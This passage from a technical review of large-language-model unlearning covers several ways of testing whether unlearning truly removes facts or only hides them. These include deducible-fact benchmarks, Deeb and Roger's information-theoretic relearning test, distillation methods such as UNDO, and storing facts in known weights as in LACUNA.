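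In the nested version, 5.3 of the original 8.6 bits of information about Mary's employer remain, because each town has about ten of the 400 employers. Someone who knows only her town can guess her employer correctly with a probability of about 10 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for someone who knows nothing.

Changing one fact, or ten facts in the same way, did little damage to the rest, but forgetting a whole relationship did much more. In the basic version, accuracy on the other relationships fell from about 95 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, a loss of roughly 90,000 to 150,000 facts out of 600,000. Iofinova and Alistarh had expected a less damaging solution, in which the model kept its knowledge and learned to give one fixed answer to every question about that relationship. The damage may have been large because the model had little unused capacity to absorb the change. Repeating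 the experiment on a larger model with the same facts would test this.

Iofinova and Alistarh made the model "forget" a relationship by overwriting it. They trained the model to give the same value for every subject in a 5 percent sample, and the change generalized to nearly all the others. *Editing as Unlearning*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, similarly argues that unlearning is a special case of editing that replaces information with a refusal or an empty answer. But a model that had never learned the relationship would spread its guesses over 400 values, while the overwritten model gives one with high confidence. The two would be easy to tell apart, so Iofinova and Alistarh's experiments don't show how close an unlearning method could get to a retrained model.

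### Contracts with shared parties

Linked facts can make unlearning harder even if none can be deduced from another. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) introduced PISTOL, a procedure for generating invented contracts. The experimenter first draws a graph of which parties have contracts with each other, then fills in the details at random, including addresses such as "442 Rcvvyy Boulevard". The answers contain only the requested detail, so a model can't raise its score by reproducing familiar phrasing. The first sample dataset has 20 sales and employment contracts among 24 parties, with 20 questions about each contract.

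Removing the contract between companies A and B was harder than removing the one between A and C, because the A–B contract is connected to more of the other parties. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports the same difference in a later test. This comparison involves only two contracts and would be more convincing with many random graphs, which the procedure can generate. Because the contract details are random, the terms of one contract generally don't follow from those of another. PISTOL therefore measures how far unlearning disturbs connected facts, and a method could pass without blocking any deductions.

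*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) introduced a method called LUNAR and tested it on PISTOL. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared LUNAR with five other methods at removing the A–C contract from Llama 2 7B. LUNAR had a forget quality of 0.08 and NPO had 0.00, while their own method, which works at a different layer for each question, had 0.80. But with only 20 questions, a model can pass at the 0.05 level with a gap of about 0.4 from the retrained model. This makes the test even more lenient than TOFU's 1 percent split.

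### Knowledge graphs from the real world

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata, where the rules linking facts are less tidy than in invented families. They picked 200 facts that each model had already learned and ran unlearning methods on them. They then tested the unlearned model on related facts, looking for chains of up to three facts that connected the target fact's subject to its object. Another language model, o4-mini, was given only the facts the unlearned model had retained, with its confidence in each, and rated from 0 to 5 how surely the target could be deduced from them.

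The score is the relative fall in this rating, so 1 means the target can no longer be inferred and 0 means no change. In most settings, the score was at least 20 percent lower when the judge saw the related facts than when it saw only the target. The size of the drop varied widely. When NPO used multiple-choice questions to unlearn facts from Llama 3, the score fell from 0.690 to 0.585. When it used plain sentences, the score fell from 0.181 to 0.010, but in that case NPO had barely removed the targets.

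*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) takes facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense associations. The unlearning methods train only on a direct question about each fact. The test adds reworded questions, reversed questions and questions that need two or three steps. On a scale where 1 is complete forgetting, NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions about Wikidata facts in Llama 3, but only 0.406 on multi-step ones.

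A model may be able to answer a question without knowing the fact it is meant to test. For example, "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" is meant to reveal whether a model has forgotten Einstein's prize, but a model that knew nothing about the prize would still answer "Einstein" because the mention of relativity identifies him. The nested facts in *Behemoth* suggest that a model may also have memorized the final answer to a multi-step question separately, so a correct reply doesn't prove that it still knows the intermediate facts.

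In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to block deductions deliberately. They built a graph of facts about the Harry Potter characters and chose 100 targets for each model. For each target, their program searches for chains of facts that lead to it. It gives each fact a weight that rises with the model's confidence in it, then picks the group of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it has found, known in mathematics as a minimum cut. To forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for example, the model might also have to forget that Arthur is Ginny's father.

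The table shows the results with NPO. "Chains broken" is an average over the chains that support each target, and partly weakened chains count in proportion to how much they were weakened. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about other facts in the neighbourhood that the model still answered the same way.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5 27B: chains broken | Nearby facts | Gemma 4 31B: chains broken | Nearby facts |
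|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

Removing everything made Gemma unusable, and its score on a reasoning test also fell to zero. The minimum cut kept the model usable and broke more chains than removing the target alone. But many targets could still be deducible with an average score of 0.926. If ten chains lead to a target and nine are broken, the score is 0.9, but the target can still be deduced through the tenth. The share of targets with no surviving chain would be a better measure. The search also misses some chains. The average over five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

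Dahal and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to the surrounding facts. Their method, NEDS, trains the model to keep the facts closest to the target, so that forgetting stays local. It scored 1.000 on the multi-step questions. Both groups present their results as better unlearning, even though Dahal and colleagues protect the kind of fact that the other group is willing to delete.

### Who decides the rules

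Whether a fact can still be deduced depends on the rules as well as the model. In the ten-fact example, removing the target and the fact about the father gave a recall of 1. Suppose the experimenter adds a rule that a man is the father of his children. The model still contains the fact that Xavier's child is Wyatt, so the fact about the father can be deduced again, and so can the target. The method has then removed only two of the three facts in the closest minimal set, and its recall drops to 0.67, although the model has not changed.

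Wu and colleagues wrote their rules for an invented world, where they can ensure that the rules hold. The rules can fail for real families, because a husband's child may be from an earlier marriage and two brothers may have different mothers. Even for the invented world, two of the ten rules listed for deducing someone's child would, as printed, count a daughter's husband or a son's wife as a child, and the rule from the Camila Flores example is missing from the list. These may be only misprints, but if the program used the same rules, some of the minimal sets contain the wrong facts.

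The 48 rules also leave out likely but uncertain conclusions. Children in EDU-RELAT were usually born in the same state as a parent, so a parent's birthplace is a strong clue to the child's, but none of the rules covers this inference. Wei and colleagues used a language model as the judge because fixed rules can't capture such evidence. They compared its ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. The judge sometimes overlooked a chain of several steps, and the students sometimes missed chains in graphs with 50 to 100 facts.

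A judge can also accept weak inferences. In one case, a model had lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge inferred it from the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. That is a reasonable guess, but a property company can own buildings by many architects. An experimenter could test how reliable such guesses are by giving the judge similar evidence about buildings the firm did not design and counting how often it concluded that the firm designed them.

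Chains are only one form of reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for using mainly chains and offers a wider range of structures. A wider range will catch more leaks and make the tests harder for any method to pass.

### Should a deducible fact count as remembered?

Wu and colleagues argue that unlearning a fact should also prevent people from deducing it from other facts in the model. For example, someone who extracts the name of a woman's husband and the name of the child he fathered can infer that the child is hers. The argument is hard to dispute for secrets and dangerous knowledge. A person who wants to hide a family relationship gains little if the model refuses to state it but answers two other questions that reveal it.

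The argument is much weaker for a request to delete particular data, where the standard is a model retrained without that data. If other documents name Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, even a model retrained without the document about her child would fail the deep unlearning test. To pass, a method would have to delete true information about Xavier, who may want it kept.

Someone would also have to choose what to delete. The husband and the father are equally good choices by the count of facts, and Wang and colleagues' method only favours deleting whichever fact the model is less sure of, which may be the one that matters more to people. Some premises are also too general to delete. Wei and colleagues point out that a model could deduce that Mount Fuji is a volcano from its crater and the knowledge that volcanic activity forms craters. Few people would want a model to forget how craters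 form just to remove a fact about one mountain.

EDU-RELAT counts a fact as deducible if an outsider could derive it from the model's answers, even if the model never derives it itself. To help test whether the model does, an experimenter could train a new model on the facts about the husband and the father but not the one about the child, then ask it who Wyatt is to Camila. If this retrained model answered correctly, a correct answer from an unlearned model would not be evidence of leftover memory. If only the unlearned model answered correctly, that would suggest that the statement itself had survived unlearning.

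## Telling removed facts from hidden ones

A model may fail every question about a fact, including questions about linked facts, while the fact remains hidden in its weights. Someone who has the weights and trains the model further, even for an unrelated purpose, may find that it answers the old questions again. To tell removed facts from hidden ones, experimenters need a definition of removal that does not depend on the model's answers, and a way to measure it.

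### No information about the answer

Deeb and Roger define removal by what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and all the training text gave that date, the original model would have slightly different weights. If an unlearning method removes the date, the weights it produces should differ between the two cases only through chance events in training, so nobody should be able to work out the year from them.

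In symbols, Y is the answer, treated as a random variable, θ stands for the original model's weights, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. If the answer is equally likely to be any of four years, the weights can contain at most 2 bits of information about it. Each birth year in Random Birthdays is actually drawn at random, whereas the randomness in the World Health Organization example is imaginary.

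Zero information is a stricter condition than low accuracy. If a model always gives the right year the lowest probability of the four, its accuracy is zero, but anyone who knows this can read off every answer, so the weights still hold the full 2 bits per fact. Some methods, including gradient ascent, push a model toward this pattern. Another method that Deeb and Roger tested trains the model on a separate false statement for each wrong option, which leaves the right year as the only option missing from that training.

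The condition is lenient in one respect, because a model with random weights satisfies it perfectly. Deeb and Roger therefore also measure accuracy on a retain set, and their main results include only runs that lost at most 5 percent of that accuracy. They limit the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, because a model that has forgotten the organization's founding year should still know that the organization is not a million years old.

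### Relearning some facts and testing others

Nobody can calculate the mutual information between billions of weights and a fact, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They randomly divide a set of independent facts into two groups and apply the unlearning method to both. They then train the unlearned model on the first group and test it on the second. If the method only suppressed the model's output of such facts in general, training on the first group should undo the suppression and raise accuracy on the second group too. Since the first group contains no clues to the second, any accuracy above the guess rate must come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning.

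Ideally, the score would be the highest accuracy on the second group that any procedure could reach. An experiment tries only some procedures, so it gives a lower bound on that accuracy. Deeb and Roger trained on four-fifths of the facts and tested on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth held out. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing, because a method should remove the fact itself, not just the model's ability to produce it in one format.

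To check that the test can detect hidden facts, they built a model that was certain to contain some. They froze the second half of the layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained the first half on random birthdays until the model answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. The weights that had learned the birthdays stayed the same, so putting the original second half back would restore the knowledge exactly.

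They also made the hiding selective. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to withhold the birth years of particular people and keep giving everyone else's. This took an extensive search for settings and several attempts. At best, the model's accuracy was 35 percent on the birthdays to forget and 82 percent on those to retain. Relearning then quickly raised the first figure to 83 percent, about the same as for the retained birthdays.

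An accuracy can be converted into a minimum amount of information with Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. With four equally likely options and accuracy a, the minimum number of bits per fact is:

2 − h(a) − (1 − a) · log₂ 3, where h(a) = −a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂ (1 − a)

| Stage | Accuracy on birthdays to forget | Minimum bits per birthday |
|---|---|---|
| After learning | 98% | 1.83 |
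| After unlearning | 35% | 0.04 |
| After relearning other birthdays | 83% | 1.07 |

The unlearned model seemed to have kept almost nothing when judged by its answers alone. The relearning test showed that it had kept at least 1.07 bits per birthday, but the true figure was at least 1.83, because the first half of the layers was intact. The test therefore detected the hidden knowledge but underestimated it, even in a case where the experimenters had arranged for all of it to survive.

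### What a negative result leaves open

If relearning recovers no facts, they may have been removed, or the test may have missed them. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a separate part of the model. Suppose a method left every stored birth year in place but added a different random offset for each person. Training on some people would undo their offsets but not anyone else's. The test would then fail to recover the other people's birth years, even though the model still stored them.

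Relearning can also depend on the format of the training data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared a model that had unlearned multiple-choice questions with one that had unlearned longer texts, and trained each on both kinds of material. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning. Deeb and Roger used different formats for the two stages, so their failure to recover most random birthdays after two of three unlearning methods is somewhat weaker evidence of removal. However, the mismatch doesn't prevent recovery in general, since the same procedure recovered most facts learned in pretraining.

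The test does not apply to skills. Deeb and Roger point out that the ability to write code, for example, would be hard to divide into two unrelated groups. They also acknowledge that removal may be more than safety requires, since a fact that is hard enough to reach might do no harm. They still aim for removal because people tend to overestimate how hard a hidden fact is to reach.

### Why the two groups must be independent

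If the first group contains clues to the second, relearning can teach the model facts that unlearning had removed. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the method had failed to remove them. A few duplicate names were enough to cause this problem in the first version of Random Birthdays.

TOFU has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues turned its invented biographies into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it could not have known any of the authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly on held-out questions about other authors. An experimenter who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably interpret it as evidence of hidden knowledge.

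Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to misleading regularities in the data. The model may also have gotten better at multiple-choice questions in general, or learned to recognize weak wrong options, as happened with *FictionalQA*. The experimenter can correct for all three effects by giving a retrained model the same relearning and subtracting its score.

Independence is hard to achieve with real facts. When Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions for overlaps, they kept only 785 of 3,260, and most of those they threw out were probably harmless.

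Prompts can also carry information into a model. Some tests automatically search for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when the string is placed before the question. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. That is slightly more than the 1,430 bits needed to specify the answers to 55 percent of 1,300 four-option questions, roughly the success rate in an earlier test. They conclude that the string may have supplied the answers.

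The calculation shows only that there was enough room for the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it could not have obtained the other answers from those. But it also compared the model's internal activations with those of the original model, which contained the answers, and some information could have entered that way. A search that did not use the original model would avoid this doubt. As a general rule, Feng and colleagues say that a test should add as little information as possible to the model it examines.

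### Same topic or same wording

Relearning can revive a fact even when the training text does not state it, and researchers disagree about what makes a text effective. *BLUR* reported that texts on the same topic as the forgotten material revive the most. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this comparison was uneven, because models made the same number of passes through each text and so trained for more steps on longer texts. When Yoon and colleagues equalized the steps and took the best score reached during relearning, most of the advantage of same-topic texts disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. Part of that effect may be the model regaining ordinary fluency, because the score measured word overlap with the original model's answers.

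They then ran a cleaner experiment on TOFU, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had unlearned ten authors. The target questions asked for an author's full name, such as that of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date. One relearning set shared the targets' topic and consisted of all the other questions about the ten authors. The other shared their form and consisted of full-name questions about authors in the retain set. An answer counted as recovered only if it contained the exact full name.

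They measured similarity of form by counting the fewest single-character changes that turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

Average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set. The same-form set revived more names after each of the three unlearning methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic set revived no names, while the same-form set revived names within a few steps. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but the same-form set restored them completely.

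The result is more striking because the same-topic set contained the missing names. One of its answers gives Kuwait City as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, which is most of what the target question asks, while the same-form set contained nothing about him.

Yoon and colleagues also gave both sets to a retrained model, which recovered 0 percent of the names at every stage up to 47 steps. The names recovered from the unlearned models must therefore have survived unlearning. This is consistent with what Feng and colleagues found on the same dataset, because a model can improve at choosing among four options without knowing the answer but is very unlikely to produce an invented person's full name by luck.

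To explain the effect, Yoon and colleagues separated each answer into its standard phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. They divided the model's average loss on the phrasing by its average loss on the name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the methods were suppressing the phrasing more than the name. Questions in the same form about other authors restored the phrasing, and the model then produced the names.

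Their remedy is to have GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in many different forms before unlearning. With gradient ascent, the ratio then settled near 1, and no names came back after 50 unlearning steps. The model was also less damaged, with a word overlap of 0.41 on the retain set, compared with 0.10 after unlearning the original questions. The 0.10 score means that the model in the earlier comparison at 50 steps was badly damaged.

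The remedy also made the test easier to pass. The relearning questions kept their old form, so their similarity to the unlearning questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22. If relearning revives names because the two sets of questions have similar forms, then less similarity should revive fewer names, even if the model retains just as much knowledge. Rewriting the relearning questions in the same variety of forms as the unlearning questions would show how much of the improvement comes from removing knowledge.

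### Relearning speed and its baseline

A simpler test is to train the unlearned model on the forget set itself and count the steps until it answers correctly again. But a count of 50 steps, for example, could mean either that the facts were hidden and came back quickly or that they were gone and the model learned them again. Deeb and Roger see this lack of a reliable baseline as the main weakness of such tests.

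Speed also depends on how the experimenter trains the model. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA brought back the names faster than training all the weights did. Some methods are designed to slow later training, so they could score well without removing anything. Deeb and Roger trained a model that had gone through one of these methods, RepNoise. After trying many settings, they got accuracy on the held-out facts as high as they got by training the original model.

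A model that never learned the material provides the missing baseline, as it did when Dorna and colleagues tested their metrics. Shortly before TOFU appeared, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used such a baseline in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* to study whether fine-tuning changes a model's skills or only how it uses them. In one set of experiments, they trained a small model to count letters, mostly the letter a, in strings generated from a formal grammar. They then fine-tuned it to count b instead, sometimes with data that always had one more b than a.

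The model could solve the new task by counting a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such an addition to an old skill a wrapper. In models fine-tuned this way with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the model's ability to do the old task. They found that old skills also persisted in models built with Tracr, a library that translates a program directly into weights, so the experimenter knows how the model counts before fine-tuning begins.

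They then trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again. This took about 100 to 3,000 steps, depending on how often the model had counted b's in its first training. A comparison model that had first learned to count only b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to count a's perfectly.

Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with models they trained to write children's stories with various features, including plot twists. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during this retraining. It includes the two of the six fine-tuned versions that started level with the comparison model.

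| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then learned to avoid them (first version) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Learned twists, then learned to avoid them (second version) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All six fine-tuned versions were ahead of the comparison model after 30 and 300 steps, though four had started ahead. Nearly all of the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each came from only 16 stories. If so, the two versions in the table wrote nine and seven stories with a twist after 30 steps, and the comparison model wrote five. That difference is weak evidence on its own. The loss is better evidence because it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models, and the comparison models never reached the same level.

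### Imitating a retrained model

Many unlearning scores, including TOFU's forget quality, compare an unlearned model's outputs with a retrained model's. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perfect match would prove that the knowledge had been removed. They trained small models in two settings where they controlled everything the models learned.

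| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set | English web text | Addition and subtraction |
| Forget set | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Size of model | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Original model's training | 2 billion tokens, half in each language | About 100 million tokens: all four operations and English text |
| Retrained model's training | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens: addition, subtraction and more English text |
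| Measurement | Loss on held-out text | Accuracy on held-out problems |

A program generated the arithmetic problems, some as equations and others as short stories about marbles or cookies. The "forget set" in this experiment represents a skill, so the experimenters could not split it into independent facts. Instead, they compared how quickly models relearned the skill, using the retrained model as the baseline.

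First they trained the original model to match the retrained model's next-token probabilities at every token of text from both sets. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell almost to zero, which is as good a result as an unlearning method that works on outputs could achieve. They did the same with a new model that started from random weights.

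They then trained all three models on the forget set for 500 steps at ten different learning rates, and recorded the best result at each step. The original model that had learned to imitate relearned both Korean and multiplication and division much faster than the retrained model did. The new imitator relearned at about the same speed as the retrained model. The difference between the two imitators appeared at every learning rate.

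Both imitators had the same design, the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must lie in their weights. The original model already had weights that could process Korean. A small change to them was enough to make its predictions look like those of a model without any Korean, and a few steps of training could reverse that change. The new model never had such weights, and its teacher had no Korean ability to pass on.

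Output matching therefore cannot prove removal, however close the match. A model can have a p-value near 1 for forget quality and still retain a skill that is hidden but easy to recover. Boglioni and colleagues report a similar gap between strong output scores and weak resistance to relearning in models that store facts in known weights.

However, faster relearning does not show exactly what survived. The original model had learned a second language, and that experience might help it learn any further language, even if it retained nothing specific to Korean. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could time both imitators as they learn a language new to both, such as Thai. If the original model were equally far ahead in Thai, its lead in Korean would be weak evidence that it had retained anything specific to Korean.

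How much the failure matters depends on who can access the weights. If users can only query the model, and its outputs match a retrained model's on every query, they can't extract more from it than from the retrained model. But Lee and colleagues compared outputs only on text similar to the training data, and unusual prompts might reveal differences. Once a company publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, matching outputs offer little protection.

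### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who has no retrained model to imitate can use an unlearned one. Lee and colleagues applied gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens on the forget set, to the original model. They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the result. The new models relearned the forget set much more slowly than the unlearned models they had imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model.

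The quality of the teacher affected how well the model imitating it resisted relearning. In arithmetic, the original model solved about 87 percent of the problems in both the retain and forget sets. After MaxEnt, accuracy was 80 percent on the retain set and 1.3 percent on the forget set, while RMU gave 62 and 6.8 percent. The model that imitated RMU's result resisted relearning less than the other imitating models did, but more than its own teacher.

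A model distilled after MaxEnt may also do badly when its outputs are compared with those of a retrained model. On Korean text, its teacher had a loss of 12.38, close to the roughly 12.45 that even guessing over the vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give. Nothing in English-only training would make a model's predictions so even, so the distilled model would probably be easy to tell apart from one trained only on English. The distilled model has mostly lost the skill but probably does not match the retrained model, whereas the imitation experiment produced a model that matched the retrained one and kept the skill.

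Training a new model from random weights takes about as much compute as retraining, but the developer has far less data to label. Retraining without the forget set requires someone to sort all the training data, whereas the unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01 percent of it, and the distillation step needs none.

### UNDO

To reduce the computation as well, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The new model is a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a random one. Each of its weights is:

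θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is a random number of the kind used to initialize weights, α (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β scales the noise. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 replaces the old weights entirely. The damaged copy then learns to imitate the undamaged unlearned model until it regains at least 95 percent of that model's performance on the retain set or completes one pass through the training data.

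In most experiments β was 0.1. With α at 0.6, an unlearned weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds only 0.012. Lee and colleagues found that α affected the results much more than β, and that shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

By Deeb and Roger's definition, shrinking the weights alone removes no information, because anyone who knows α can recover the old weights by dividing by 1 − α. If UNDO removes a skill, most of the removal must happen during the distillation that follows. This is plausibly because the damaged model has to rebuild its abilities, and the teacher's outputs train it to rebuild only the ones it should keep.

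Lee and colleagues measured resistance to relearning on a scale on which the unlearned model scores 0 and the retrained model scores 1:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_retrained − P_unlearned)

P is each model's performance on the forget set after relearning. For example, if relearning brought accuracy on multiplication and division to 80 percent in the unlearned model, 20 percent in the retrained model and 35 percent in the UNDO model, robustness would be 0.75.

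The UNDO experiments used values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with computation, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, clear gains began at about 0.55. With α at 0.6, distillation used about 35 percent of the original training data for language and 20 percent for arithmetic. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as the retrained model and used 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining needs.

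They also compared UNDO with other methods after 0, 40 and 500 steps of relearning. Gradient difference and MaxEnt did well before relearning but quickly lost their effect. RepNoise and SAM, which looks for weights that can change with little effect on the model's outputs, were designed to resist relearning but also deteriorated as it continued. UNDO gave the best combination of retained performance and resistance in both settings, though its advantage was less clear on a larger pretrained model.

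UNDO also lowers performance on the retain set somewhat. In arithmetic, MaxEnt had already reduced accuracy in addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 percent. Distillation could stop at 95 percent of that, so the final model might solve only about 75.5 percent of the problems. A developer with the resources to sort the data and retrain gets equal resistance without the performance loss caused by the unlearning method, using at most two-thirds more computation than UNDO's strongest setting.

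## Storing facts in known weights

A relearning test shows only indirectly whether a fact is still in the weights. A more direct test would check whether unlearning changed the weights that store the fact, but that requires a reliable way to find those weights.

### Why search methods cannot check one another

Researchers have several methods for locating a fact in a model. One ranks neurons by how active they are when the model produces the fact. Another switches neurons off one at a time and ranks them by how much the model's prediction worsens. Suppose an experimenter grades the second method by treating the top neurons from the first as the fact's true location. A high grade shows that the two methods agree, but both could be wrong in the same way, such as by favouring neurons that help with any sentence about a person. A low grade could mean that the second method is right and the first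 is wrong. Boglioni and colleagues call this approach circular because nothing outside the two methods shows where the fact is.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, partly avoided the problem. They identified parts of the weights that seemed to encode particular concepts and found that unlearning methods barely changed them. Directly deleting those parts did remove the knowledge. This shows that the model needs those parts to express the concept, but not that they hold everything the model knows about it.

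The way out of the circle is to choose the location before the model learns the fact.

### New sentences in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) stored facts in known weights, using 156 sentences that define things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model and picked 0.1 or 1 percent of its neurons at random. They trained only the weights leading out of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence, then counted how many of the neurons each of five localization methods found.

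The best method was Hard Concrete, which learns to switch off many neurons at once. When the sentence was stored in 0.1 percent of the neurons and the method could select 0.5 percent, it found more than 80 percent of the right ones in three of the four models. A random list of the same length would have found about 0.5 percent of them. Because the list was five times as long as the correct one, at least four-fifths of its entries were wrong.

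Nobody knew which neurons stored the text that the models had memorized in pretraining, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that each method picked and measured how much accuracy fell. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, switching off 0.5 percent of the neurons lowered accuracy on the target text by 57.7 points and on other memorized texts by 14.7. Removing one postal address also impaired the model's recall of other addresses. Either the method was imprecise or the model stores related texts in shared neurons. If the neurons are shared, a single text in an ordinary model may have no location of its own.

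### Masking gradients

Chang and colleagues froze the rest of the model while it learned one sentence. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model on all the texts together. In ordinary training, each text produces a gradient, which shows how to change every weight so that the model predicts that text better. Gradient routing blocks parts of the gradient for selected texts, so that those texts change only a chosen part of the model.

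Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees into extra neurons, which they then deleted. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of the model's knowledge of forests than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. They suggest that the extra neurons also come to handle the unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the model learns less about forests, an effect they call absorption. The method also made the model perform worse on the other stories.

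Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the technique in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their version, selective gradient masking, lets forget-set texts update only the chosen weights. It switches those weights off while the model trains on retain-set texts, so the model learns to work without them. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the chosen weights, the model retained as much from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1 percent as many.

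They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring its biology performance took 350 steps of further training, the same as for a model that had never seen the articles on biology or three related subjects. After removal with RMU, it took 50 steps. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tests a related way of isolating memorized text, using stories repeated 128 times and random strings.

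These methods store knowledge in known weights so that it can be deleted. Boglioni and colleagues use the same kind of mask to store knowledge in chosen weights, then test whether unlearning methods target those weights without being told where they are.

### How *LACUNA* stores the records

The testbed, released in July 2026, uses two pretrained models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion. Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 invented people from PANORAMA and divided them into six groups. They gave each group a random, non-overlapping 5 percent of the eligible weights, which are all weights except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks of layers. Three groups form the forget set and three the retain set, so 15 percent of the eligible weights store records to forget and another 15 percent store records to keep.

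They then continued the models' pretraining on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens of personal records and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about the same people. For each text, the program computes the gradient for every weight and multiplies it by the mask:

masked gradient of weight i = m_i × gradient of weight i

For a text about someone in group 2, m_i is 1 if the weight belongs to group 2 and 0 otherwise. For ordinary text it is always 1. The program adds up the masked gradients for a batch of texts and then changes all the weights in one step.

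Suppose a batch contains an advertisement with the phone number of someone in group 2, a question about someone in group 5, and an ordinary web page. The advertisement and the web page both affect group 2's weights, and the question and the web page both affect group 5's. Only the web page changes the 70 percent of eligible weights that belong to no group.

Training on ordinary text also updates every weight, so the masked weights contribute to the model's general abilities as well as storing records. To make masking practical at 7 billion parameters, the program packs the masks into one 32-bit number per weight, with one bit for each mask.

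Finally, they trained the models to answer questions in the right format, using data about 150 of the 1,200 people. This stage updated only the last two blocks, so the masked weights did not change.

Boglioni and colleagues checked that masked training had not damaged the models. Scores on four general benchmarks stayed close to those of the pretrained models and of models trained on the same data without masks. The largest difference was 4 percent, for the 7B model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On harder questions from the same source, the difference went the other way. A classifier trying to detect masked training from the weights did little better than guessing, so an unlearning method has no obvious easy way to find the mask.

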